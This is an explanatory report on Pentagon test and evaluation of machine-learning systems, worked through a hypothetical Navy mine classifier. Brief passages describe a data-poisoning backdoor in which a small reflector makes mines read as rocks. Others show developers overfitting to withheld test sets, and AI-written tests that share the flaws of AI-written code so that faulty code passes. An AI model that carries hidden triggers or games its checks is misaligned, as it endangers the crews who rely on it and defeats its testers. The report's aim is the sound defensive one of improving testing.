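CDAO divides its test guidance into four frameworks, which cover the model, its integration into a system, its human users and operational testing. Under the model framework, testers evaluate and document the model and its data, and choose measures that suit the system and the mission. CDAO wrote the guidance for working testers and hoped it would get those without machine-learning expertise to an "~80-90% solution." The Department of Defense guidebook covers similar topics in more technical detail and puts the data before the model.

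Testers first check that the labels are right, the formats are consistent and nobody has tampered with the files. Wrong labels distort every later result. If 5% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect classifier scores only 95% accuracy. Testers then check whether the data suit the mission. Synthetic images need particular care because a model may learn patterns that exist only in the simulation. The guidebook recommends comparing the statistical structure of real and synthetic images and checking whether the model scores differently on the two.

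The department requires programs to verify, validate and accredit data for their intended use, but according to the guidebook, as of 2025 no official guidance explained how to do this for machine-learning data. The services had not published procedures for the models either.

The next step is to choose measures, and a poor choice can do damage long before the test. The guidebook describes a hypothetical detector for chemical weapons whose maker earns a bonus for catching attacks. The maker then trains it with a heavy penalty for missed attacks and almost none for false alarms, and the detector may go off so often that troops cannot use it. Testers therefore need to know what the developers were trying to maximize.

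Single scores that combine several kinds of error can hide the same problem. The *F1 score*, a common one, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A mine classifier with 90% recall and 60% precision has the same F1 score, 72%, as one with 60% recall and 90% precision, but the second misses four times as many mines. The guidebook notes that commanders would rarely consider two such models equally good.

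Averages across classes can mislead as well. Suppose a test set holds 900 images of a common mine and 100 of a rare one, and the classifier recognizes 95% of the common type and 45% of the rare type. Pooling all the images gives a recall of 90%, while averaging the two types equally gives 70%. Testers should report which method they used and, preferably, the recall for each type.

Most classifiers produce a score for each object, and the operator or developer sets a threshold above which the object counts as a mine. Developers can compare thresholds by plotting recall against the *false-alarm rate*, the share of harmless objects that the classifier flags. Testers should fix the threshold before the test, since a vendor could otherwise report recall at one threshold and the false-alarm rate at another.

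### Rare targets and false alarms

The guidebook points out that a dataset that mirrors real frequencies may be the wrong choice for rare and important events. If one sonar contact in 500 is a mine, a representative sample of 1,000 contacts will contain about two mines, too few to measure recall. Testers therefore add more mines, but this inflates precision.

Consider a classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. In a test set of 1,000 contacts, 10% are mines. The classifier finds 90 of the 100 mines and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 harmless objects:

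precision = 90 ÷ (90 + 45) = 67%

In the channel where the Navy will use it, only 1% of contacts are mines. Out of 1,000 contacts, the classifier finds 9 of the 10 mines and wrongly flags about 49.5 of the 990 harmless objects:

precision = 9 ÷ (9 + 49.5) = 15%

About two in three alarms were correct in the test, but fewer than one in six will be correct in the channel, so divers who inspect every alarm will mostly find rocks. To keep precision at 67% in the channel, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.45%.

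Testers should therefore report recall and the false-alarm rate, then calculate precision for the share of mines they expect in each mission. This calculation assumes that the two rates stay the same in the new place, but they may not, because a rocky channel has more objects that resemble mines.

### How many trials are enough

CDAO lists "how much test is enough?" among the questions that AI makes harder to answer. Part of the answer comes from ordinary statistics. A vendor might report that its classifier found all 20 mines in a trial. A classifier with a true recall of 86% would do that about 5% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that recall is much better than 86%.

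If a model succeeds with probability *p* in each independent trial, its chance of succeeding *n* times in a row is *p*ⁿ. To show a success rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence, testers need enough trials that a model just at the 95% limit would have no more than a 5% chance of a perfect run:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 = 58.4

That means 59 trials without a failure. Showing 99% takes 299, because 0.99ⁿ first drops below 0.05 at that point.

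A small test that allows no failures also rejects many good models. A classifier with a true recall of 98% would pass the 59-mine test only about 30% of the time. Testers can allow one miss if they use 93 mines, or two if they use 124. All three tests protect the Navy equally well against a classifier whose recall is below 95%, but the 98% classifier would pass the 124-mine test about 55% of the time.

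These numbers refer to independent trials, and images of the same mine are not independent. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, made up of 20 images of each of 50 mines. The *within-group correlation* describes how closely results for the same mine agree. At zero, success on one image gives no information about the next. At one, the classifier gets either all 20 images of a mine right or all 20 wrong. If every group has *m* images and the correlation is *r*, a standard approximation gives the equivalent number of independent images:

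effective number = total images ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is 1,000 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 149 images. For a recall of 90%, the usual 95% margin of error is then about 4.8 percentage points, compared with 1.9 points if all 1,000 images were independent.

More images of the same 50 mines help very little. With 200 images of each mine, the Navy would have 10,000 images, equivalent to about 165 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to no more than about 167. Adding 50 new mines with 20 images each would raise the equivalent number from 149 to about 299. These figures depend heavily on the correlation used, so testers should estimate it from the results rather than assume a convenient value.

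### Results by operating condition

A classifier can meet its requirement overall and fail on one kind of seabed, so testers break the results down by seabed type. Smaller groups give less certain results. For the classifier that found 24 of 40 mines on rippled sand, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from roughly 45% to 75%. That is enough to reject a claimed detection rate of 90%, but a commander still would not know whether the classifier will miss a quarter of the mines or half of them.

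The number of trials grows quickly with the number of conditions. Four seabeds and three burial depths make 12 combinations. To show 95% recall in each, the Navy would need 12 × 59 = 708 mines in independent trials, with no misses. Few programs could run that many trials. They can concentrate on the conditions in which a miss would do the most harm, or accept weaker evidence for the others and report that it is weaker. Pooling neighboring conditions also saves trials, but it is valid only if the model behaves similarly in them, which is doubtful for learned components.

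Testers should also break down the results by what matters to the mission more than by the labels available. Labels often record what was easy to write down, such as date and depth. If no one recorded the height of the sand ripples, testers cannot tell from the results that ripples caused the misses. The Department of Defense guidebook therefore has testers check whether the data are labeled for every feature that matters to the mission.

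### Robustness and calibration

To test robustness, engineers change an input slightly and compare the model's new answer with the old one. For the sonar classifier, they might add background noise in ten steps and plot recall at each step. If recall stays near 90% up to the noise level of a busy harbor and then drops sharply, the result helps the Navy decide where to use the classifier. The changes must not alter the correct answer. With enough noise, even an expert could not find the mine, so a miss would no longer count against the model.

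Engineers also alter images to cause errors, as an enemy might. These changes can reveal weaknesses that natural noise would almost never expose, though an enemy may have no practical way to alter a sonar image so precisely. Neither kind of test adds mines to the sample. A thousand noisy copies of images of 50 mines show how the model responds to noise, but they still cover only 50 mines.

According to the guidebook, *robustness* has two meanings in this field. A robust model may be one that is insensitive to small changes, or one whose worst performance is still acceptable. A classifier that consistently misses half-buried mines, with or without noise, is robust only in the first sense. The guidebook also cautions that the model's robustness may be related to the whole system's in complex ways. Some weaknesses arise only in conditions that the system rarely meets.

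*Calibration* is how closely a classifier's confidence scores match the actual share of mines. For example, if a classifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the contacts it scores at 0.8 are mines. To check this, testers group contacts by score and compare each group's average score with its share of mines. If 200 contacts have scores near 0.9 but only 140 (70%) are mines, the classifier is overconfident by about 20 percentage points. Such an error could mislead a commander who has one dive team and must choose between two channels, even if the classifier's recall is good.

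Calibration depends on how common mines are. Scores that are accurate in a test set with 10% mines will usually be too high in a channel with 1%, for the same reason that precision drops. Developers can often correct the scores without retraining the model, but they need a reasonable estimate of the share of mines in the channel.

A model can also do well on a limited test by chance, or for a reason that will not hold elsewhere. Engineers look for such cases with *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the answer. A map that highlighted the line attached to each dummy mine would expose the false clue described above. A map that highlights the mine itself is weaker evidence, because it shows which part of the image affects the answer but not what pattern the model uses there.

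### What testers document

Two short documents accompany the test results. A *data card* describes where a dataset came from, when and why it was collected, what the labels mean, how developers changed the data and what its known limitations are. A *model card* describes the model's type, intended use, measured performance and known weaknesses. The Department of Defense manual requires both in a program's test strategy. It also requires operational test plans to explain which data are synthetic and how the test data relate to the training and validation data.

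The development team usually writes the model cards, so testers should treat them as claims to check. If a card records heavy use of synthetic images, for example, testers should look closely at performance on real ones. The guidebook says a detailed model card is a good sign about the contractor's work, and advises programs to keep test data from the whole history of development.

To interpret the statistics above, a reader of the test report would also need the number of separate mines and sites, the threshold, the results for each condition, and how many times the test set had already been used.

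### How reuse weakens a withheld set

That last number matters because a test set can lose value even if developers never see its images. A developer who repeatedly submits versions and keeps only the changes that raise the score is slowly fitting the model to the withheld images.

Selection alone has a measurable effect. Imagine 50 versions of a classifier, all with a true accuracy of 90%, whose errors are independent. Testers run each on the same 1,000 items. Luck will move the scores around the true value with a standard deviation of

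√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000) = 0.95 percentage points

The highest of 50 such scores lies, on average, about 2.25 standard deviations above the true value. The winning version will therefore appear about 92% accurate, two points better than it is. On 1,000 new items, its expected score would be 90%.

A fixed requirement makes the problem worse. If the contract requires 92%, a version whose true score is 90% would reach it by luck roughly 2% of the time. Among 50 such versions, the chance that at least one reaches it is about 60%. A developer can therefore meet the requirement without cheating, just by continuing to try and submitting the best result.

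Real versions of a model usually share many errors because developers train them on similar data, which reduces the winner's expected advantage from luck. If the scores had a correlation of 0.75, that advantage would fall to about one point. But developers who adjust each version in response to the previous score can gain more from reusing the test data than they would by simply selecting the best version.

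CDAO argues that test results should guide data collection and model improvement, as well as the decision whether to field the model. If testers tell a vendor that its classifier misses half-buried mines, the vendor can gather suitable images and fix the weakness, but the test images that revealed it no longer represent an unfamiliar problem. Testers could move those images to the shared test set and replace them with new ones. The growth in test data that the manual requires would then also repair some of the damage from reuse.

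Other precautions require fewer resources. Testers can limit the number of submissions, report only pass or fail, and reserve a final portion of the test data to use once, on the version the program intends to field. A pass-or-fail result still reveals some information about the test data, so reporting only that slows the loss of the data's usefulness but doesn't prevent it.

A civilian program offers part of this protection. In July 2026, the federal standards agency NIST described a program in which developers can volunteer models for testing on hidden data in a closed environment (NIST, 2026). This makes test items less likely to end up in training data. But secrecy alone would not stop a developer from testing 50 versions and advertising the best one.

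### The JATIC tools

Doing all this by hand would be slow, and many military testers have little background in machine learning. CDAO responded with the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a collection of software for testing models. Bennet (2022) reported in *DOD Office Launches Software Prototype Challenge for AI Test and Evaluation* that the office asked companies for prototypes in November 2022. The program has funding from fiscal 2023 to 2029, according to OpenTeams, which publishes documentation for one of the tools.

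Its first products dealt with software that classifies images or locates objects in them. Several correspond to the steps above. CDAO's 2024 slides describe Terminus, which divides data into training, validation and test sets while keeping subgroups balanced, and RealLabel, which uses a model's answers to find labels that may be wrong. DataEval checks datasets for faults and bias and estimates performance. The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) alters images to imitate the effects of real sensors, and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox generates attacks. Another tool turns results into PowerPoint reports.

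A shared interface called MAITE connects many of these tools. NRTK's *JATIC Interoperability* explains that MAITE gives testers a standard way to evaluate a model under a range of test conditions, so they can use NRTK's altered images in the same procedure. The tools can calculate recall for every seabed in the labels, but they cannot make up for missing data on mines that nobody surveyed, and testers must still decide how many misses the Navy should accept.

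Some of the software, including IBM's toolbox, was open source before JATIC began. The company Kitware also released its robustness and saliency-map toolkits openly. Outsiders can therefore inspect some of the methods even when they cannot see a program's data or results. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* reports a one-year, $2.2 million award to continue developing its toolkits after JATIC's first phase.

There is much less public evidence of JATIC's use than of its development. CDAO cites a survey of programs that found widespread interest in shared test infrastructure, and says that its staff have supported tests for various AI programs. It does not name those programs or say whether they used JATIC. MITRE's *Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) Test and Evaluation Tools* describes a project to use or evaluate the software, which is not evidence that any program relied on it to decide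 whether to field a model. Test reports that the department has not released may well include such cases.

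## Testing inside software factory pipelines, and retesting after each update

A test score applies only to the version of the model that was tested, and software factories are designed to replace versions quickly. If the Navy retrains its mine classifier every month, testers must decide after each retraining which old results still hold and which tests to repeat.

Two Pentagon documents cover tests inside software factory pipelines. The Department of Defense's *Software Developmental Test and Evaluation in DevSecOps Guidebook* (January 2025) advises developmental testers. DevSecOps is the practice of handling development, security and operations together, with as much automation as possible. The department's Manual 5000.96, which covers operational tests of software, took effect in December 2024. Both documents divide the work into phases, from planning to operation, with control gates between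 them.

The guidebook relies heavily on a *definition of done*, often a checklist that each increment must pass before release. Developers write most of it. Developmental testers review the list, clarify vague items and may add tests of the whole system, because developers sometimes focus too narrowly on their own modules. The team updates the list every cycle. Tests of earlier features stay on it as *regression tests*, which check that a change has not broken something that used to work.

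Under Manual 5000.96, operational testers also assess the software before it leaves the test and pre-production environments, and they run an operational test before it reaches users. If the pipeline's data are too weak to judge effectiveness, they must test independently. The program's test strategy must include realistic mission scenarios for each release.

Neither document covers machine learning in any depth. The guidebook gives it less than a page and defers to the AI guidebook that the Department of Defense (2025) issued a month later. That page lists four problems that rarely arise with ordinary software: checking the training data, testing the software environment used for training, testing the components that implement learning, and writing statistical tests. Manual 5000.96 mainly makes CDAO responsible for issuing guidance on AI. A test team therefore has to combine several documents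 to test one model update.

### One update through the pipeline

Suppose a survey team returns from a muddy harbor with 3,000 sonar images. Divers have identified the objects in them, and the developers want to use the images to improve the classifier.

The first step is data intake. When a programmer submits ordinary code, the pipeline lists the open-source packages in it and checks them for known vulnerabilities. For images, someone has to verify the divers' labels, because security controls can show that nobody altered the files after they arrived but cannot detect that a diver mistook a rock for a mine. Someone also has to record where the images came from and make sure that no image used for training appears in a test set.

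Next, the pipeline compiles ordinary code and runs *unit tests* on small pieces of it. The software that trains the classifier needs unit tests too, and the guidebook gives the example of checking that a neural network is properly connected. This tests the training software, but a network that passes may still find no mines. The developers should also save the data version, the training settings and the finished model together, so they can later trace how a faulty model came about. The security approval covers access to the training servers and the tools on them, but not how well the training worked.

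The pipeline then runs its automated tests. An ordinary regression test normally gives the same result each time it runs on the same code, but a test of a model compares a score with a threshold, and the result depends partly on chance. If the pipeline requires 90% recall on 200 mines, a model with a true recall of exactly 90% would fail about 44% of the time. A developer could retrain the model until a version passed, so the pipeline should record every attempt.

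Automated testing still helps because teams retrain models so often. For this reason, CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) recommends connecting model tests to the tools that run training jobs and catalog model versions. But code coverage does not assure that a neural network functions only as intended, even though the DevSecOps guidebook presents automated tests with "full coverage of software execution paths" as such assurance for software.

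In the security scan, some tools check the source code for weaknesses and others probe the running program. Human testers then try to break in. Scanners may catch malicious code hidden in a model file, but they are unlikely to find a *backdoor*, a response that an attacker has trained into the model with poisoned data. For example, the classifier might label any mine with a certain small reflector as a rock. The Department of Defense's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* adapts the department's security framework to AI systems.

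Security approval may soon take less time. In October 2026 the Army launched Project Gatekeeper to speed up accreditation of vendors' software. Mitchell (2026) reported in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* that the Army plans to add frontier models to the security testing. A slow security review gives testers time to measure performance. If the review gets faster, performance testing may become the step that delays a release, and managers may want to shorten it.

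Manual 5000.96 is inconsistent about who makes the release decision. One passage assigns both release and deployment to the product owner, while another assigns release to the development team's lead and deployment to the program manager. Each program has to settle this in its test strategy, and all three people work for the program. Their checklist for ordinary software might include "the operator can export a chart," but the classifier's checklist needs figures, such as at least 85% recall on mud and no loss of more than two points on any other seabed. Under a continuous authorization, the release needs no new security approval, so these figures may be the only check that prevents the release of a worse model.

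During deployment, the team installs the software, checks that it works with other systems and keeps the old version ready to restore. Operational testers must confirm that this restoration, called *rollback*, works under realistic conditions. Rolling back the classifier means restoring the model, its alarm threshold and its image filters together, because a threshold chosen for one model may be wrong for another. The team can also run the new model silently beside the old one for a few missions and compare their outputs. Operators also need to know what changed, because a crew that has learned to double-check the old model on rippled sand may not realize that the new one is weaker on rock.

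Once the software is in use, ordinary monitoring detects crashes, delays and intrusions, and users report faults to a help desk. Neither reveals a missed mine, because the vehicle finishes its survey and the log shows a normal mission.

Manual 5000.96 defines regression testing as a search for defects in *unchanged* areas of the software after a modification. This works well when, for example, a programmer edits the map display and leaves the sonar reader alone. But retraining can change any part of a model's behavior, so the team has to repeat all the model tests each time.

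### What the named factories have published

The Army's Project Linchpin comes closest to the pipeline described above. According to DefenseScoop's *Army rethinks its approach to AI-enabled risks via Project Linchpin* (2024), it was the Army's first formal acquisition program for bringing AI into weapons and other systems, meant to validate both the Army's own algorithms and those of outside companies. An article in War on the Rocks described the plan as a government-owned version of industry's MLOps pipeline, the tools and routines for training, testing, releasing, monitoring and retraining models. The Army planned to use it first for intelligence sensors. Patel, who led the project, told DefenseScoop (2023) that machine learning "is almost never done." A model performs worse when it meets new kinds of data in the field, so the team brings that data back, retrains the model and sends it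 out again.

The Army has published less about how it verifies the models. Slides from PEO IEW&S (2023), the Army office in charge of the project, compare Linchpin to a gym, listing verification standards under its rules and an "AI BoM," a bill of materials for AI, under security. An overview distributed by CSIAC (2024), a Pentagon information center, includes "measurement of model performance" under verification and validation. It also describes models optimized for each sensor and user, which could add a lot of testing because each version of a classifier tuned for a different sensor is a separate model.

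European Security & Defence's *The Pentagon's new Project Linchpin* (2025) explains that central standards should mean individual programs don't have to write their own. Most of this public material describes plans, with little information on how well a model had to perform or how many failed.

The Navy's Rapid Autonomy Integration Lab (RAIL) is closer to the mine-hunting example because it deals with software for unmanned vessels. Captain Pete Small, the program manager, said in 2021 that companies would bring their code to the lab, and that the government and industry would combine it into one baseline they could test, certify and deploy (Breaking Defense). Seapower's *Navy Implements New Process to Standardize Development of Autonomous Unmanned Systems* describes a six-phase process that begins with a software factory.

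A 2022 slide from NAVSEA, the Navy command that builds and buys ships, outlines a plan for automated tests of compliance and performance, hardware-in-the-loop tests (which connect real equipment to a simulation), and trials in the water. Water trials are sensible because a simulation may leave out the conditions that cause a model to fail. The slide contains no results. A later NAVSEA notice restricted the lab's documents to the Pentagon and its contractors, so the thin public record is poor evidence of how well the lab tests models.

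ExecutiveGov reported that the Navy program office intended to run the lab's code through Platform One for information assurance and cybersecurity, with separate in-water assessments. Kessel Run's tanker tool is planning software, so its success does not show that the factory can verify a learned component.

The Department of War's web page *DT&E of Software Guidebook* describes a Pentagon survey on government testing in the Software Acquisition Pathway. The organizers will not link results to particular programs, but they may highlight lessons "that are positive." Anonymity should make program offices more candid, but other testers may hear little about the failures, though those would probably help them most. The January 2025 guidebook has "Lessons Learned" entries for test plans and the definition of done, but they contain only a promise to add information later.

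### Gaps in the rules for updating models

Records from real programs are hard to obtain, so Lugo and Davis applied the rules to a hypothetical system that combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. It runs on computers near the front, where communications are unreliable. They applied the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway to it, then did the same with a conventional flight-planning program. Comparing the two helped them separate problems specific to AI from general weaknesses in the pathway.

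Lugo and Davis rated the guidance on five subjects as explicit, partial or absent. They rated data, traceability, life-cycle management and human oversight as partial. Only testing was rated explicit, because they counted CDAO's supplementary guidance. A program office that overlooks this guidance may fall back on tests designed for conventional software. The flight planner had few such problems.

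The rules require programs to protect training data and plan for the rights to use it, but they do not clearly require standards for label quality or a way to track dataset versions. A program could field its first model and later find that it lacks the documentation to retrain that model.

On traceability, Lugo and Davis found no clear requirement to record the datasets, training settings, model values and software used in each release. Without that record, a team might be unable to tell whether a bad target recommendation came from a software attack or from poisoned data. It might also be unable to return to a version it knows was sound.

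Life-cycle management has more support. A 2025 memo from the White House budget office backs contract terms for monitoring, rollback and minimum performance of new versions. But the rules do not specify how much drift is too much or what should trigger retraining or a new approval. Lugo and Davis warn that programs may therefore treat a retrained model like any other software update. They propose a sub-path for AI programs, with a required annex on data and a support plan that defines these triggers in advance.

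One author made all of these ratings, drawing on personal experience in defense acquisition, and no second analyst checked them. The study covers only planning, so it cannot show what real programs do after fielding a model. Its list of governing documents includes the 2020 test instruction but omits the December 2024 manual on testing AI, which requires data cards and model cards in the test strategy. The gap in data documentation is therefore probably smaller than the rating suggests, although the cards do not specify when to retrain a model.

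### What drift monitors can detect without labels

At sea, nobody knows what most sonar contacts are, so a monitor cannot calculate recall. It can still compare new data with old data, using measures such as the brightness and texture of the images, the spread of the model's confidence scores, and the share of contacts that the model flags. If the model was trained on images of sandy seabed and the vehicle enters a muddy harbor, a monitor that tracks image texture may give a warning on the first day.

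Such a warning shows that conditions have changed, but not that the model has become worse. A new sonar setting could change every image without affecting recall. Conversely, an enemy could introduce a mine that looks like an ordinary boulder, and the image statistics would barely change.

Rare targets make the problem much harder. In a channel where 1% of contacts are mines, a classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate raises about 59 alarms per 1,000 contacts, and only 9 of them are for real mines.

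If the classifier's recall then fell to 45%, the average would drop only to 54 alarms per batch of 1,000 contacts. Chance moves the count by about 7 or 8 from one batch to the next, so the monitor would probably not detect the drop, even though the classifier would be missing more than half the mines. The Navy would need about 11,000 contacts before the drop equaled two standard deviations, even if nothing else had changed.

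An increase in alarms is easier to detect, but its cause is hard to determine. If the share of flagged contacts rises from 5.9% to 9.3%, mines may have become five times as common, or the false-alarm rate may have risen from 5% to about 8.4%.

The Navy could measure recall directly by placing dummy mines at known positions along the route and counting how many the vehicle finds, though the result would apply only to the types of mine that the dummies imitate. Divers could instead inspect a random sample of the contacts that the classifier dismissed, but this would usually be less efficient because nearly all of them would be rocks.

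### When old evidence expires

A drift warning is one reason to retest. Any change to the model, the equipment around it or the mission is another. How much to repeat depends on what changed. A reasonable schedule for the mine classifier might look like this:

| Change | Results that still hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New map display | Model scores, if the installed model gives the same answers on a fixed set of images | The display, and whether operators read the alarms correctly |
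| New alarm threshold | The model's confidence score for each image | Recall and false alarms, recalculated from those scores, and the operators' workload |
| New sonar or image filter | Tests of unrelated code | The model, on images from the new equipment |
| Retrained model | Tests of unrelated code | The model under all conditions, then its use by operators |
| New seabed or type of mine | Results for the old conditions | The model and the operators in the new conditions |

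Test results can also go out of date when the software stays the same. An enemy that learns how the classifier works may change its mines without setting off a drift monitor. The test strategy should give results an expiry date, perhaps a year for a harbor that the Navy surveys often. It should also set the triggers for retesting before the model is in use, because a program manager with a deadline has a reason to dismiss a monitor's warning.

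Small losses can also add up. If the rules let each update's recall be up to one percentage point lower than the previous version's, recall could fall by ten points over ten updates even though every update passed. Testers can prevent this by also comparing each new version with the last one that went through an operational test.

### Comparing two versions on the same targets

Testers learn more about an update if they run both versions on the same targets. Suppose the Navy has a test set of 1,000 separate mines. The old model finds 900 and the new one finds 920:

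| | New model finds it | New model misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Old model finds it | 880 | 20 |
| Old model misses it | 40 | 60 |

The two models agree on 940 mines, which give no information about which model is better. On the other 60, the new model fixes 40 errors and makes 20 new ones. *McNemar's test*, a standard test for paired results, uses only these disagreements:

(40 − 20)² ÷ (40 + 20) = 6.67

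If the two models were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favor one as the other, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time (p ≈ 0.01). If the testers treated the paired results as two separate samples, p would be about 0.12, and they might conclude that the update had made no difference.

The new model is very probably better on average, but all 20 new errors could involve the same type of mine. Suppose the test set contains 25 cone-shaped mines, and the old model found 22 of them but the new one finds only 2. Recall for that type has fallen from 88% to 8%, while recall for all other types has risen from 90% to 94%. An enemy that discovered this could lay only cone-shaped mines.

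Testers should therefore list the new errors by type of mine, seabed and depth before they look at the overall result. Some groups will seem to get worse by chance. With 20 groups and the usual 5% significance level, testers could expect about one false signal even if the update had changed nothing. But chance is a very poor explanation for the result on the cone-shaped mines. If the models were equally good on them, the odds of all 20 disagreements going the same way would be about 1 in 500,000.

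The Navy would probably hold back this update and train again with more images of cone-shaped mines. If it needed better recall on the other types immediately, it could run both models and raise an alarm when either one found a mine. That would cause more false alarms. The test set contains only mines, so testers would need a second comparison on rocks and other harmless objects to measure false alarms.

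### AI-written code and the September 2026 instruction

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on September 8, covers both AI that writes code and AI that is part of the finished product.

Pentagon procedures require developers to treat AI-generated code as "unverified input." The code, and any automated tests an AI writes, must go through the same or similar reviews and security tests as code written by people. Reviewers must look for security flaws, safety problems, logical errors and license violations, and a human must approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to security or safety. Developers remain fully accountable for the code, which Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, took to mean that personnel could be "on the hook" if things go badly.

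In GovCIO's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*, Kurt Jarvis, chief technology officer of the Air Force Sustainment Center's software directorate, compared AI to a new intern and said he had not changed the quality standards at his pipeline gates. Keeping the same standards makes sense for ordinary code, because a good test exposes a fault whoever wrote the code. It works less well if the same AI writes both the code and the tests, because an AI that misreads a requirement may make the same mistake in both, letting the faulty code pass. The instruction requires teams to record which models and versions they used to generate or test software. These records should help them find other code with the same fault.

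The instruction requires measurable performance benchmarks for every AI-enabled capability. The deploying organization must verify satisfactory performance before deployment and monitor the benchmarks during operation. These requirements partly fill the gap in life-cycle management that Lugo and Davis described three months earlier. But the section on AI sets no minimum scores, does not require an independent tester to verify the benchmarks and does not specify which results should lead to retraining or withdrawal. Monitoring recall also requires true labels, and a program without them may instead monitor whatever is easy to measure, such as the number of alarms.

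The instruction also directs operational testers to accept validated automated test results, security scans and data from systems in use as evidence if they have "sufficient operational fidelity." *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* similarly proposes that validated developmental results count toward operational findings earlier. This could spare testers from repeating trials. For a learned component, though, an automated score is good operational evidence only if the test images resemble what the model will encounter on its next mission, and the instruction leaves testers to judge whether they do. The instruction still requires periodic independent government tests of cybersecurity.

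Software developed with research or prototype funds is exempt from the instruction until it moves into acquisition or operational use. A prototype mine classifier built with such funds could therefore go through months of demonstrations before any of these benchmarks applied to it.

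## Defense Innovation Unit prototypes

The mine classifier in the earlier sections is hypothetical, but the Navy does run machine-learning models on underwater vehicles that hunt for mines. The software pipeline that updates those models began in 2022 as a Defense Innovation Unit prototype. Under the unit's usual contract, called an "other transaction agreement", a prototype succeeds if it meets the standard that the company and the government agreed on. The choice of standard and of who applies it therefore matters more here than in a program with compulsory operational tests.

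### From problem statement to production contract

A project starts when a military organization, called the partner, brings the Defense Innovation Unit a problem. The unit checks that companies already sell something relevant, then publishes a problem statement. Its current rulebook for these competitions, *Commercial Solutions Opening (CSO)* (2026), calls for broader statements than ordinary government solicitations, so that companies can propose ideas the unit had not considered. For example, the Navy might ask for a way to keep its mine classifiers up to date without specifying a recall or a false-alarm rate.

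| Step | Who judges | Main criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Brief of about 5 pages or 15 slides | Government evaluators | Relevance, originality, technical merit |
| Pitch | Government evaluators | The same, plus price, schedule, data rights and the company's viability |
| Full proposal | The unit's subject matter experts | Technical approach, deliverables, schedule, price |
| Prototype, usually 12 to 24 months | An approving official | Technical goals, agreed success metrics or an unusually good result |

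A company can get through the first three steps without running its product for the government. The pitch includes a demonstration only if the problem statement calls for one. Evaluators judge each brief and pitch on its own merits rather than against other submissions, so a "competitive" award does not mean that two classifiers processed the same sonar images.

The company and the government negotiate the success criteria as part of the agreement. At the end, according to DAU's *Contracting Cone*, an official must state in writing that the prototype met its key technical goals, satisfied the agreement's success metrics, or achieved "a particularly favorable or unexpected result" that justifies production. Suppose a classifier reaches 75% recall against a target of 90% but is very good at finding damaged seabed cables. If the Navy has a use for that, the official could approve production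 on the third ground. The official can also approve part of a prototype while work on the rest continues.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a Pentagon guide revised in 2023 suggests, but does not require, telling companies how the government will judge success. Companies that finish a prototype project may receive a "success memo" from the unit. Public descriptions do not make clear whether this memo is the same as the official's written determination.

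None of these steps requires an independent tester, but a partner can bring one in. The Navy could have a government laboratory run the classifier on withheld images and make the score a success metric. But the partner has to think of this during the negotiations and find the money.

GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) counted 450 prototype agreements from fiscal 2016 through 2023, of which 62 had led to production. The unit puts its rate of reaching production at 51% because it counts only projects with at least one completed prototype. Neither figure measures how well the products worked. Officials told GAO that a good prototype may not reach production because the program office cannot secure long-term funding.

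GAO also examined the unit's five performance goals from before its 2023 reorganization. Only two had numerical targets, which were to award an agreement within 60 to 90 days and to complete a prototype within 12 to 24 months. About 85% of awards missed the 90-day limit. GAO recommended measurable goals for the unit's new strategy. In May 2025, the unit reported that it was setting up a working group to write them, according to GAO's page on the recommendation.

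### The Responsible AI Guidelines

The unit has its own procedure for AI prototypes. In March 2020 it began turning the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI into questions for project teams. C4ISRNET reported that the staff spent 15 months consulting outside experts, including researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They also tried out the ideas on prototypes in predictive health, underwater autonomy, predictive maintenance and supply chain analysis, according to a unit statement reproduced in *Defense Innovation Unit; Responsible AI Guidelines* (Currier, 2021). The unit published the guidelines in November 2021, with one worksheet each for planning, development and deployment.

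During planning, the team defines the problem and assesses the risks. Crowell & Moring's *DIU Issues Step-by-Step Guidelines for Defense Stakeholders to Responsibly Use AI* lists the main considerations: who might use the technology, who might be harmed, what the harms might be, and how to avoid them before the system is built and after it is deployed. The worksheets also cover the choice of metrics, checks for unintended bias and plans for handling errors. By the deployment stage, the discussion includes how the vendor will monitor and update its model.

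For the mine classifier, most of these questions call for a written argument. For example, a team can explain without data that a missed mine endangers a ship's crew and that a false alarm wastes a diver's time. The questions about metrics, bias and monitoring require measurement. A useful answer on bias would give recall for each type of mine and seabed, but the project team decides what score is good enough.

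The Defense Innovation Unit's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* describes the process as collaborative and says that success means the issues have "at least been surfaced and documented," not necessarily that the team has resolved them. The guidelines therefore work better for finding problems than as a standard for acceptance.

Eleven vendors with active prototypes used the worksheets in 2022. One was reluctant to explain how it checked for unintended bias because it feared revealing commercially sensitive details of its algorithm. The unit promised confidentiality and told the vendor that source code was neither necessary nor sufficient to answer the question. The unit asked instead for a description of the metrics used in training and deployment, and the vendor agreed. This was a sensible request, since a tester can learn more about bias from recall broken down by condition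 than from reading the code.

Several vendors at first gave answers too short to assess. The unit now suggests allowing two to six hours for each worksheet, or more for risky projects, and including this work in the contract so that vendors can price it. The review reports that vendors who understood responsible AI well performed better overall, and recommends considering this when choosing companies. With 11 vendors and no published scores, this is weak evidence that the worksheets improved anything, since competent companies would probably do well at both responsible AI and the rest of the work.

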